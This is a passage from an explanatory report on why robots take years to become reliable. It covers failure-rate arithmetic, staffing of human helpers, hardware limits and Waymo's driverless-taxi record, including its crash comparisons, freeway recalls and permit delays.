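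GXO's count of more than 100,000 totes is less impressive, because it comes to only about 115 a day since the commercial agreement. The true total may be much higher, or the robots may spend little time on this job. Neither figure shows how often a person had to step in.

### Why each nine is new work

Raising a robot's success rate from 99% to 99.9% means eliminating nine in ten of the remaining failures. These are rarer than the ones engineers have already fixed, so they take longer to find. At 200 actions an hour, a robot that succeeds 99% of the time produces ten failures in five hours. At 99.99%, ten failures take 500 hours to appear, and each could have a different cause.

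Checking a fix takes longer too. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, engineers need about 3,000 successes in a row, or 15 hours of running. For 99.99%, they need about 30,000 successes. Retraining the network can change its behaviour in any situation, so they then have to start the count again.

The causes of failure also change as robots become more reliable. A robot that fails one time in ten may mostly have trouble grasping, which more training data can improve. When a robot fails once in 10,000 times, the cause may be a smeared lens, a loose connector or a weak network signal. *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Bogle and Corpuz, 2026), written by two Agility engineers, describes humanoids as "distributed systems with actuators" that have limited computing power and unreliable WiFi. If an action depends on ten parts that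 each work 99.9% of the time, it succeeds only about 99% of the time. To raise that to 99.9%, engineers have to make each part work 99.99% of the time.

Some failures are easier to catch than to prevent. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford doctoral thesis (Agia, 2026), presents monitors that run alongside the policy. A policy usually plans a short stretch of movement and replans before finishing it, so successive plans overlap. If the plans differ where they overlap, the robot is probably about to move erratically. Another AI model checks the camera images to see whether the task is progressing. The monitors need no recordings of past failures. They don't make the policy more skilful, but they can stop the robot in time for someone to help.

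By Rodney Brooks's rule of thumb, a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid demonstration (*Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*). He then allows at least ten years of steady improvement to get from a laboratory demonstration to 99.9%, and ten more for every further nine (*Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, 2025).

A nine is a tenfold drop in failures, or 3.3 halvings, so Brooks's rule of ten years per nine implies one halving every three years. At the rate Tesla's driving system has improved, a nine would take five and a half years. At software AI's rate on a fixed task, it would take about 15 months. The rate that applies to manipulation matters because a robot that is two nines short would need two and a half years to gain them at the fastest of these rates and twenty at the slowest.

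Brooks has decades of experience, but most of it predates robot foundation models, and he offers no data to support the rule. Generalist AI's box-folding success rate rose from 81% to 99% between two models released five months apart, a 19-fold drop in failures. That was one company's test of a repetitive task, and it stopped at 99%, before the nines Brooks considers hardest. Early progress can clearly be much faster than one nine a decade, but there is little evidence about the third and fourth nines.

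### How many robots one person can rescue

A robot that fails can still be useful if someone can get it going again, as in the warehouse picking cell. Call the number of failures per hour λ and the time each rescue takes, in hours, τ. One robot then takes up λτ hours of a person's time every hour, and N robots take up Nλτ. A person has only one hour to give each hour, so Nλτ can't exceed 1, and

N ≤ 1 / (λτ)

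At 200 actions an hour and a 99% success rate, λ is 2 failures an hour. If a rescue takes three minutes, τ is 0.05 hours and one person can cover at most 10 robots. At a 99.9% success rate, λ falls to 0.2 and the limit rises to 100 robots. Cutting the rescue time to 18 seconds would also raise the limit to 100, even with the success rate still at 99%.

Real crews need spare capacity because failures happen at random, and if two robots stop at once, one has to wait. In the standard queueing model of machines and a repairer, where rescue times also vary at random, about two of a helper's ten robots are stopped at any moment. The average stop lasts eight minutes, including three for the rescue. With five robots, it lasts a little over four minutes. With 100 robots at 99.9%, it lasts about 25 minutes, because a much longer queue can build up.

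Two people sharing 20 robots do better than two people with ten each, at about six minutes per stop. This favours large remote centres. But the model assumes failures are independent, whereas a batch of damp boxes or a network fault can stop many robots at once. Helpers also need breaks and time to work out what happened.

Whether a robot saves money can depend on how many robots each helper covers. El Financiero's *Los robots pueden pegar a la ventaja manufacturera de México* (2026) cites an estimate by the bank JPMorgan that a humanoid in an American warehouse would cost $10 to $12 an hour to run, compared with about $30 for a person. JPMorgan estimates that two robots currently do the work of one person, so the pair would cost $20 to $24 an hour. If that figure excludes the cost of rescues, a $30-an-hour helper covering five robots would add $12 an hour, making the pair more expensive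 than the worker, while a helper covering 50 would add only $1.20.

Cheaper human help can also make robots economical. Reflex Robotics, a Brooklyn company that makes a wheeled humanoid, uses remote operators in countries with lower wages and claims that one operator can control several machines, according to Inc. Russia. A remote operator can free a stuck gripper, but can't easily pick up a robot that has fallen over.

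### Failures that nobody can undo

The formula counts only the time a helper spends on rescues, which is a poor measure of the harm a robot can do. A software agent can become more reliable by retrying, without becoming more skilful. If it writes a correct program 90% of the time, automatic tests catch every mistake, and the attempts are independent, three attempts give it a 99.9% chance of success.

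A robot can also retry if it misses a bottle that is still in the bin, but not after it drops a pan of hot oil. Even if nobody gets burned, someone has to clean the floor and cook another dinner.

Rare injuries can cost more than all the routine help robots need after failures. Three minutes of a person's help costs $1.50 at $30 an hour. If one failure in 10,000 causes an injury that costs $500,000, an illustrative figure, injuries add an average of $50 per failure. Edwards (2025), in *Why iRobot’s founder won’t go within 10 feet of today’s walking robots*, reports Brooks's advice to stay at least three metres away from full-size walking robots.

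Agility designed its fifth-generation Digit to put down its load and squat when it meets a safety situation it can't interpret (Black, 2026, *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*). These extra stops increase λ, but each should be much less serious than a collision.

Some software failures are just as permanent. A program can delete the only copy of a file or publish private medical records. In 2012 a faulty trading program cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. But developers can often let a software agent work on a copy and inspect the result before it affects anyone, which they can't do with a robot working in someone's kitchen.

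### Hands, cables and batteries

Better software can't fix every cause of failure. A human hand has about two dozen ways of moving and roughly 17,000 touch sensors, according to Newman. Some robot hands have 27 ways of moving, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but none of those sensors can withstand heavy use. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, told The Economist that robot hands can be extremely dexterous but can't match the sensitivity of human hands, which can easily find a single grain of sand by touch.

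Cables wear out because every movement of a joint bends them. Reflex wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. El Español's *Si el salario deja de importar* (2026) equates this to four years of work at ten movements a minute, which assumes the robot never stops. At that pace, a wire that lasted a million bends would break after ten weeks. A demonstration of a few minutes can't reveal this kind of fault.

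Battery life is another obstacle to working a full shift. A humanoid's battery holds about two kilowatt-hours, and normal motion uses a few hundred watts. The battery would last nearly seven hours at 300 watts and four at 500. Reflex says two-legged robots usually run for only two to three hours and claims more than 16 for its own robot, whose wheels let it stand still without using power to balance.

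Agility relies on fast charging instead. Its fifth-generation Digit can work for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge. That would allow almost 22 hours of work a day, consistent with the target of more than 20 reported in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026). It would also mean over 5,000 charges a year. Ordinary lithium-ion batteries last for perhaps one or two thousand full charges, so Agility needs longer-lasting cells, partial charges or regular replacements. Customers won't receive this model until the first half of 2027, so nobody has yet tested these figures over a year of work.

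Almost all the electricity a robot uses turns into heat inside its body. An electric motor's force is proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings is proportional to the square of the current. Holding twice the weight therefore produces four times the heat, even if the arm doesn't move. Boston Dynamics has shown its Atlas robot carrying a 23-kilogram fridge, but motors that can do this for a minute may overheat if they do it all morning.

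Engineers can't escape these limits by making everything smaller, as chipmakers did, because a robot has to be big enough to lift its load. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's guess that today's machines are perhaps four times larger than they need to be to lift what a person lifts.

### The computer on board

Software AI can run on as many chips as a data centre can power, but a robot has to carry at least some of its computing, mainly because exchanging data with a data centre takes time. A glass knocked off a worktop reaches the floor in less than half a second, so a slow response may arrive after the glass has broken.

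*Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026) explains that many robot models divide the work between two networks. A large planning network processes the scene and updates its plan a few times a second. A small network turns the plan into motor commands hundreds of times a second. At 500 commands a second, the small network has two milliseconds for each one, but a round trip to a computer in the same building can take ten. The small network therefore has to stay on the robot, while the large one can run elsewhere if the connection is good.

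A top-end data-centre chip uses 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. The Jetson Thor, a common choice for robots, uses 40 to 130 watts and has about a tenth of the computing power of NVIDIA's B200 data-centre chip. By Chiam and colleagues' own figures, a data-centre chip would take well over an hour to drain a robot's battery, although they say it would do so "in minutes". Cooling the chip on a robot would still be impractical.

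These limits keep robot models small. Most leading ones have 5 to 14 billion parameters, while the largest language models have trillions. Figure runs its model entirely on the robot, but Physical Intelligence runs π0.7 on a separate data-centre chip. NVIDIA's 14-billion-parameter DreamZero needed two such chips to update about seven times a second.

Chiam and colleagues tested whether robots could share a chip. Each calculation by DreamZero gave a robot its next 1.6 seconds of movement, so the robot would stall if the next answer took longer than that. One chip could serve seven robots, with 99% of answers arriving within 1.16 seconds. The team assumed a ten-millisecond connection. They also used a shortcut in the calculation and did not check how well the robots would do their tasks with it.

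That arrangement suits a factory with its own computers better than a house with patchy WiFi. Wherever the large network runs, the robot must be able to stop safely if the connection fails, and each of these stops adds to λ.

### Brooks's case against learned dexterity

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, Brooks raises an objection that better motors and batteries wouldn't answer. He starts from the industry's sales pitch that a humanoid will be able to take over any manual job without changes to the workplace. To do that, it would need to use its hands about as well as a person does.

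After more than 60 years of research, most robot hands are still two parallel jaws or a set of suction cups. One German manufacturer sells over 1,000 varieties of parallel-jaw gripper. According to Brooks, nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry.

Companies building humanoid robots hope that neural networks will learn dexterity from videos of people using their hands. Brooks objects that video records movement but not touch or force. He thinks a robot's main task is to decide what forces to apply and when, and that the movements follow from those forces.

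The companies can point out that learning from large datasets worked for speech, images and language. Brooks replies that engineers had first put a lot of knowledge about human perception into those systems. Speech recognition, for example, used methods from telephone engineering that kept the parts of a sound a listener needs, so the network learned from signals that contained the right information. Video of hands lacks much of the information about touch, and more video won't supply it. Brooks concludes that expecting humanoids to replace people in manual work within decades is "pure fantasy thinking".

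He also quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on the limits of teleoperated demonstrations. Operators get no force feedback at the wrist and have little control over individual fingers. Holson guessed that this limits precision to about one to three centimetres, which is enough for folding towels.

Some of the best evidence against this argument comes from Holson's own challenges. Physical Intelligence's robots managed his key and peanut-butter tasks using vision alone. A camera can't measure force, but it can see some of its effects, such as a knife bending or peanut butter spreading. These effects are harder to see inside a bag or when the hand hides the object. The robots also succeeded only about half the time, so Brooks could well be right about reliable work.

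Robot hands have also improved. The newsletter It Can Think, which Newman links to, judges that some now roughly match human hands in dexterity and sensing, though not in strength, robustness or ease of manufacture. If that is right, companies can start recording the touch data that Brooks says is missing. His point about working life still stands, because a sensitive fingertip that wears out quickly can't collect data or do work for years.

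A robot can also be useful without human-level hands, as Digit shows. Brooks wouldn't disagree, since his own company sells wheeled warehouse robots. That business also gives him a commercial reason to doubt humanoids. He expects plenty of robots called humanoids in fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's models. His argument is much stronger against a machine that can do any manual job than against one that folds laundry with a gripper.

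### Homes or factories first

The Economist expects early general-purpose robots to do low-value, low-intensity work, perhaps at home. Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026), a Spanish translation of the magazine's editorial, predicts that the robot revolution will probably begin there. It cites experts who expect the first million humanoids in American laundries and kitchens within 5 to 15 years. Many chores take so little strength that a robot doing them would not be dangerous, and few people would object to a machine that loads the dishwasher, whereas workers often resist automation. El Español reports that Jim Fan of NVIDIA also thinks homes will come first, though its columnist disagrees.

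Light use solves much of the wear problem. At one hour a day and ten movements a minute, a cable rated for 20 million bends would last 91 years, so a home robot could use much cheaper parts. An hour's work also fits easily within one battery charge. At 200 actions an hour, a robot with a 99.93% success rate would fail about once a week in a home where it worked an hour a day, and 16 times a week in a warehouse where it worked two shifts a day.

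Robots in homes will find it difficult to reach the 99.93% success rate per item that would limit rescues to one a week. Figure's robot completed 56% of its chores in unfamiliar houses, equivalent to failing on about one toy in 25 when tidying. That failure rate is about 60 times too high. If the owner is out when the robot gets stuck, the chore ends there unless a remote operator can help.

Even a weak robot can hurt people. It could spill boiling water, for example, and a home may contain a toddler who doesn't know to keep away from the robot.

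Warehouses and factories have staff nearby and tasks that suit today's robots. Black calls them "low-hanging fruit" because jobs like feeding a machine or filling a tote are ready to be automated. In *Humanoids and manufacturing*, an automation veteran interviewed by Koetsier expects humanoids to become common in both within a decade, but probably not in homes soon. The journalist James Vincent told Science Friday that factories were more reasonable than homes, and that people would be controlling the robots sold for homes.

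Businesses can also spread the cost over more hours. Dynamo, an investment firm, estimates that Agility's Digit robot, at $8,500 a month, matches the cost of warehouse labour only if it works about 330 hours a month. A household that used it for an hour a day would pay eleven times as much per hour of work. Home robots therefore have to be much cheaper, but the materials for Agility's fourth-generation robot cost $125,000. McKinsey estimated that humanoids can compete with human labour at a price of $20,000 to $50,000, and that homes might require an even lower price.

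People who expected humanoids to work in factories before homes are already right about paid, repeated work. Digit has had a commercial job since 2024, and GXO plans to use it in two more warehouses in early 2027. Sales are harder to predict. A million humanoids would be enough for fewer than one in a hundred American households, so enthusiasts could buy that many even if the robots still needed help every day. Homes could then have more robots than factories do, even if home robots were still years behind in reliability.

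## Driverless cars: the longest record of robots among the public

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has run driverless taxis as a paid daily service for years, which no company has yet done with household robots. City streets are uncontrolled, with weather, roadworks and people who behave unpredictably. Driverless cars have operated there long enough to show how many years can pass between a good demonstration and a paid public service.

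### From an empty motorway to half a million rides a week

| Date | Stage | Years since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Ernst Dickmanns's van drives itself on an empty German motorway | |
| March 2004 | No vehicle finishes the first DARPA race, in the Mojave Desert | 17 |
| November 2007 | Six cars finish DARPA's race on mock city streets | 3.7 |
| January 2009 | Google starts its driverless car project, later Waymo | 1.2 |
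| October 2020 | Waymo opens rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in Phoenix | 11.8 |
| May 2024 | Waymo gives 50,000 paid rides a week | 3.6 |
| March 2026 | Waymo gives 500,000 paid rides a week | 1.8 |

Dickmanns, an engineer at the Bundeswehr University Munich, fitted a Mercedes van with cameras and computers, and it drove about 20 kilometres at up to 96 kilometres an hour. In 1995 a later car from his team drove itself for about 95% of the trip from Munich to Denmark. A person stepped in every nine kilometres on average.

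DARPA, the American military's research agency, revived the field with prize money. In its 2004 race the best vehicle covered about seven miles of a 142-mile desert course. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and in the 2007 race the cars coped with other traffic. Public rides without a driver began 13 years after the 2007 race, and reaching 500,000 rides a week took more than 18 years.

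Removing the backup driver took most of the 13 years. By October 2010, Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with someone ready to take over. Waymo launched its first driverless tests in Phoenix in 2017, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). The public had to wait another three years to ride without a driver.

Waymo then grew very fast for a while. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggested that Waymo could reach a million by early 2026. Rides had grown fivefold in the year to May 2024 and fivefold again in the next 11 months, but they only doubled in the 11 months after that, to 500,000 a week.

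### Counting cars, cities and rides

Counts of Waymo's fleet soon go out of date. A recall in December 2025 covered about 3,000 vehicles. When Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) relayed Bloomberg figures that added up to at least 3,800. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a recall in November 2026 covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, so the fleet probably grew by half in 11 months.

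Counts of Waymo's cities differ. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 on 2 September. On 17 November, Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, counted 15 cities, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counted 13 operating areas. Part of the difference may be whether they count San José separately from San Francisco.

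Rides are harder to count because Waymo has hardly updated its national figure. In late October it was still "more than 500,000" a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. California's data are much better because the state makes operators report every quarter. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports a record 1,528,823 rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, up 50% from a year earlier.

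If Waymo's national total was still 500,000 rides a week in September, the states other than California accounted for about 143,000 of them. Based on Bloomberg's fleet figures, each car would then have given about 12 rides a day outside California and 24 inside it. Cars in the newer markets may be half as busy, or the national total may have grown since March without Waymo announcing it.

Even in California, Waymo's summer was weak before September. It gave 4.08 million rides in the quarter, 3% fewer than in the previous one, although its cars drove 18% more miles. The cars had no passenger for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown ahead of demand, that cars may have been driving around new territory, or that a break in freeway service may have left them in the wrong places. Whichever explanation is right, a shortage of cars doesn't seem to have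 held Waymo back that summer.

The economic effect is still tiny. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, and Waymo's safety update at 170 million miles put the company's total at over 4 million miles a week, or roughly one in every 15,000 miles driven. Waymo would reach 1% of American driving in about 12 years if it grew 50% a year, or in about three years at the fivefold annual growth of 2023 to 2025.

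### The people behind the empty seat

When a Waymo car is unsure what to do, it can send its camera images and a question to a remote worker. The worker answers or suggests a path, but the car keeps control of the steering and brakes. Some problems need a person to go to the car. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes an app called Honk through which Waymo pays people around $20 to do things like shut a door a passenger left open.

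Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter, or about one every 205 miles. That is four stops for every 100 rides, but the cars carried no passengers for nearly half the miles. If the stops were spread evenly over all the driving, only about two rides in 100 included one. The number of requests may be higher, since a car might also get help without stopping.

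METR had to leave Waymo out of its driving trend for lack of data, and this count is a rough substitute for the missing failure rate. It was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters, with no improvement. But two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and the pause in freeway service changed the kinds of road the cars used.

On an ordinary day, this help needs few staff. If a car averages 20 miles an hour and each stop takes two minutes of a helper's time, both guesses, the staffing formula for stuck robots gives up to about 300 cars per helper.

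On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm, and they met more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests piled up, cars waited at junctions for answers, and Waymo had to suspend the service. The staffing formula leaves out shared failures like this one. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could make more decisions without help.

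Waymo's cars still had trouble on unusual days after that. On 4 July 2026, disabled Waymo cars probably contributed to huge traffic jams in San Francisco, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026), and the mayor asked the state for new rules on large events and emergencies.

Brooks thinks a service with hidden helpers falls short of what companies promised. He says "self-driving" originally meant a car with no driver on board and no remote driver giving it control inputs, and people imagined a family car that could take them anywhere. Waymo's cars meet the first part of that definition, because their helpers only give advice, and a car that gets advice every 205 miles is doing nearly all the driving. But Waymo doesn't sell a family car, its taxis stay inside mapped areas, and the service can't run without people on call.

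For estimating the lag, the number of people needed per car matters more than whether the cars are called driverless. A conventional taxi needs one driver for every car, and even if Waymo needs one helper for every 30 cars, it has removed most of the labour. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether the business makes money. He calls Waymo the indisputable leader among deployed services.

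### Tesla and the Chinese operators

Tesla's service shows why it matters where the company's employees are. It began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, ready to stop the car. In the San Francisco area, where Tesla had no permit for driverless cars, an employee sat in the driver's seat. In January 2026 Tesla started offering some Austin rides with no employee on board, and observers filmed other Teslas following these cars. Shortly before these rides began, Brooks wrote that Tesla had "put on a facade of being operational". Tesla's 2025 service, with an employee in every car, was therefore only a pilot with paying passengers, about five years after Waymo's public launch.

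Chinese companies are much closer to Waymo. Baidu's Apollo Go began charging for rides with no staff in the car in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, less than two years after Waymo's launch in Phoenix. In October 2025 Baidu reported a peak of 250,000 such rides a week, the level Waymo had reached six months earlier. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in several Chinese cities. Baidu's remote staff can take over the driving through a mobile connection, and a car wouldn't meet Brooks's definition while they were driving it.

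Waymo's rivals took about as long, so its long timeline is harder to attribute to one company's caution. Baidu started its project in the early 2010s and also took roughly a decade.

### How many safe miles are enough

The constant-failure formula also works for distance. If a car has serious crashes at a rate of r per mile, its chance of getting through n miles without one is

exp(−r·n)

The chance of a clean record falls to 5% when r·n equals −ln 0.05, or almost exactly 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the car would have had a more than 95% chance of at least one serious crash. A clean record over n miles therefore supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that the rate is below 3/n, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero or even close to zero.

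Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this to deaths in "Driving to Safety" (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a driverless car is at least as safe, a company would need

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, they would need 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same cars 400 years.

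A single death greatly increases the number of miles needed for the proof. The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 after one death and 6.3 after two, so a company with two deaths would need about 580 million miles. Waymo's cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by the end of 2025, although in both another vehicle had run into the Waymo.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove safety by test driving before they put cars on sale. Waymo's history supports this. By June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost RAND's first figure, and it could only drive that far by carrying passengers for nearly six years. Regulators had to allow this before anyone had the evidence to justify it.

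Test requirements don't come close to filling this gap. One provision in California DMV's *Proposed Regulatory Text* (2025) called for 100,000 test miles in the conditions in which the vehicle would operate. If a car drove them without an injury crash, that would show only that its injury crash rate was below 30 per million miles, while human drivers in Waymo's cities have fewer than four per million.

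The same arithmetic will apply to household robots. If a thousand robots each work an hour a day for a year without seriously injuring anyone, they work 365,000 hours in total. We can then be 95% confident that the rate of serious injuries is below one in about 122,000 hours. At that rate, a million robots used as much could still cause up to about 3,000 serious injuries a year.

### What Waymo's crash comparison found

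Waymo compares its crashes up to June 2026 with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same five areas. It counts every crash, regardless of who caused it.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag released in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

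The Waymo figures come from crash reports that the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. The figures for human drivers come from police reports, and Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. A city-wide average would be unfair because Waymo may drive more in busy districts, so the researchers give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

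The researchers also raise the human injury rate to account for crashes that people don't report to the police, which are 32% of injury crashes by a federal estimate. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The researchers don't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything favours the human drivers.

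Waymo had about three serious-injury crashes, compared with an expected 58. With so few crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from roughly an 85% reduction to a 99% reduction. But the result has held up as the miles accumulated, with eWeek reporting a reduction of 85% over 56 million miles and Waymo (2026) reporting 94% over 220 million.

Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varies between cities more because of the humans than because of the cars. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles, but its own rates were fairly similar, at 0.67 and 0.86. The human benchmark is 2.7 times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles. An error in that benchmark would also make the headline percentage wrong.

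Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, compared with human drivers, is larger at intersections than in rear-end crashes. Its cars had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. They had 88 in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, compared with 169 for human drivers. These rear-end crashes make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. The comparison doesn't separate out crashes in which the Waymo was hit from behind, so it can't show how many a better driving system could have avoided.

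The company did this analysis itself, though it uses public reports and publishes a list so that others can repeat the work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an outside group funded by American insurers, found a crash rate in Phoenix 76% lower than for human drivers, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. The institute's researchers warned that differences in reporting rules make such comparisons difficult.

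Waymo's cars need help every couple of hundred miles but have an injury crash only about every 1.5 million miles. The gap can be this large because a car in trouble on a city street can usually stop and wait for advice. It may hold up traffic, but it is stable and harmless while it waits. A walking robot can't safely do the same, as its problem with emergency stops shows. A car on a freeway can't either, because traffic approaches it at 65 miles an hour.

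### Freeways, closed for the second time

The human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the comparison is no evidence that Waymo is safer there. California approved paid rides on freeways around San Francisco and Los Angeles in March 2024, when Waymo's tests on San Francisco freeways had all used a safety driver, according to Axios' *Waymo receives approval to operate on San Francisco freeways* (2024). Waymo didn't offer these rides to the public until November 2025, and the 20-month delay was due to the company's own caution rather than the permit.

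In April and May 2026 several cars drove into closed ramps and construction zones. Waymo withdrew from all freeways in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return to service on 29 July, beginning in Phoenix. The withdrawal had lasted a little over two months, but the fix didn't hold.

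Between 1 October and 9 November, 11 Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes. Three did so on the last day, three days after Waymo changed its operating limits to keep its cars away from such closures (Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) gives the dates). On 6 November, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped using freeways in its other markets too. It was still working on a remedy on 20 November, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports.

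Nobody was hurt when Waymo's cars entered the closed lanes. At a little over 4 million miles a week, the 11 entries amount to only about one for every two million miles of Waymo's total driving, though the rate per freeway mile must be higher. A company could easily drive 100,000 test miles without seeing one. Across a fleet this size, they happen every few days, close to road workers on foot, and regulators evidently won't accept that.

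Roadworks are hard for driverless cars because they change a street after it has been mapped, and robots face the same problem of changing surroundings in homes. Waymo's cars compare what they see with a detailed map made in advance, which gives a street some of the advantages of a controlled setting. When a crew closes a lane with cones, part of the map becomes wrong overnight, and the car has to work out what a displaced cone or a worker's gesture means.

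CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that Waymo will keep testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. Waymo has thus gone back from paid service to supervised tests on these roads, about a year after the public launch. Measuring the lag only up to the first launch would leave out this reversal.

### The time that permits and investigations take

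California requires permits from two agencies. The DMV decides whether a driverless car may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers and charge them. The CPUC says its permit is an additional requirement for companies that already have the DMV's.

Waymo took nine years to complete these steps. California let it test with safety drivers from 2014 and without them from October 2018 (Route Fifty, *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars*, 2018). In September 2021 the state issued the first permits that allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to charge for rides, but Waymo's still required a safety driver (California DMV, 2021). Waymo couldn't charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. Arizona required much less, and Phoenix had such rides nearly three years earlier. San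 Francisco is also a harder place to drive, so the permits can't explain all of the difference.

A more recent case gives a cleaner estimate of the delay. The DMV approved a large expansion of Waymo's area on 21 November 2025, and CPUC (2026) approved it on 14 August 2026, almost nine months later. Waymo opened in San Diego 18 days after that. When the DMV gave its approval, Waymo was planning to carry its first riders there in mid-2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The second permit may therefore have delayed the opening by about two months rather than nine, unless Waymo had already allowed for the wait in its plan.

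Investigations can take longer because they reopen questions a company thought it had settled. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some had passed school buses that were letting children on or off. Most of the known violations happened after the company said it had installed the fix. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix works. Federal investigators are also examining a January crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

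Regulators keep adding rules as the fleets grow. California's updated regulations set new standards for remote staff and let local emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area, according to Sierra Daily News. These rules address problems that a fleet of 50 cars would hardly have caused.

At worst, a single accident can end a driverless-car programme, which gives other companies a strong reason to go slowly. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her several metres. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company hadn't been open about what happened. General Motors, which had spent over $10 billion on Cruise, gave up on the taxi business in December 2024.

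### Are cars a fair guide to other robots?

Driving is in some ways easier than most of the jobs people want robots to do. A driverless car should touch nothing except the road. Streets have lanes, signs and a highway code, and the car returns every day to a depot, where staff clean its sensors and replace worn parts.

But driverless cars have had to go through permits, recalls and hundreds of millions of miles of driving because a mistake at 40 miles an hour can kill someone. A slow household robot that weighs 30 kilograms might avoid much of this. Companies also built the early driverless cars before neural networks were good at recognising objects. A new kind of robot can start with far better software than Google had in 2009, so it could take less than the 13 years that cars needed after the 2007 race.

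If danger were the main cause of the delay, safer machines that avoid contact, such as delivery drones, should have reached paid service sooner. Zipline, an American company, started delivering blood to hospitals in Rwanda in October 2016, about two years after it began work on drones and four years before Waymo's public launch. Its drones flew over thinly populated hills and dropped their packages by parachute, so they never had to land at the hospital or touch anything there. By April 2024 Zipline had made a million deliveries.

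Drone delivery took much longer in the United States. Amazon announced its delivery drones in December 2013 and made its first deliveries to American customers in December 2022. Zipline didn't have federal permission to fly its American deliveries out of sight without observers on the ground until September 2023, seven years after it began long flights in Rwanda. Busier airspace, more people below and stricter rules explain more of that difference than better technology, which can't explain much because Zipline already had aircraft that worked. Amazon's drones have also had accidents, including one in October 2025 when two hit the same crane in Arizona.

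The history of farm machines partly supports the same conclusion. A tractor in a private field meets few people and can stop at any moment. John Deere sold satellite steering from 2002, with a farmer still in the cab, but only in January 2022 did it present a tractor that could till a field with the cab empty. Steering along a line was easier than noticing a person or a fallen branch, and the company needed two more decades, and much better cameras and neural networks, before it was ready to trust the machine to do both. In 2022 California's workplace-safety board still refused to relax a rule that requires an operator at the controls of a moving tractor.

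These cases suggest that danger to bystanders and the resulting rules can add several years, while reliable perception can take a decade or more even where few people are around. Drones and tractors don't provide much evidence about physical contact, but milking robots do. Dutch farms installed the first commercial ones in 1992, and they attach suction cups to a live animal several times a day.

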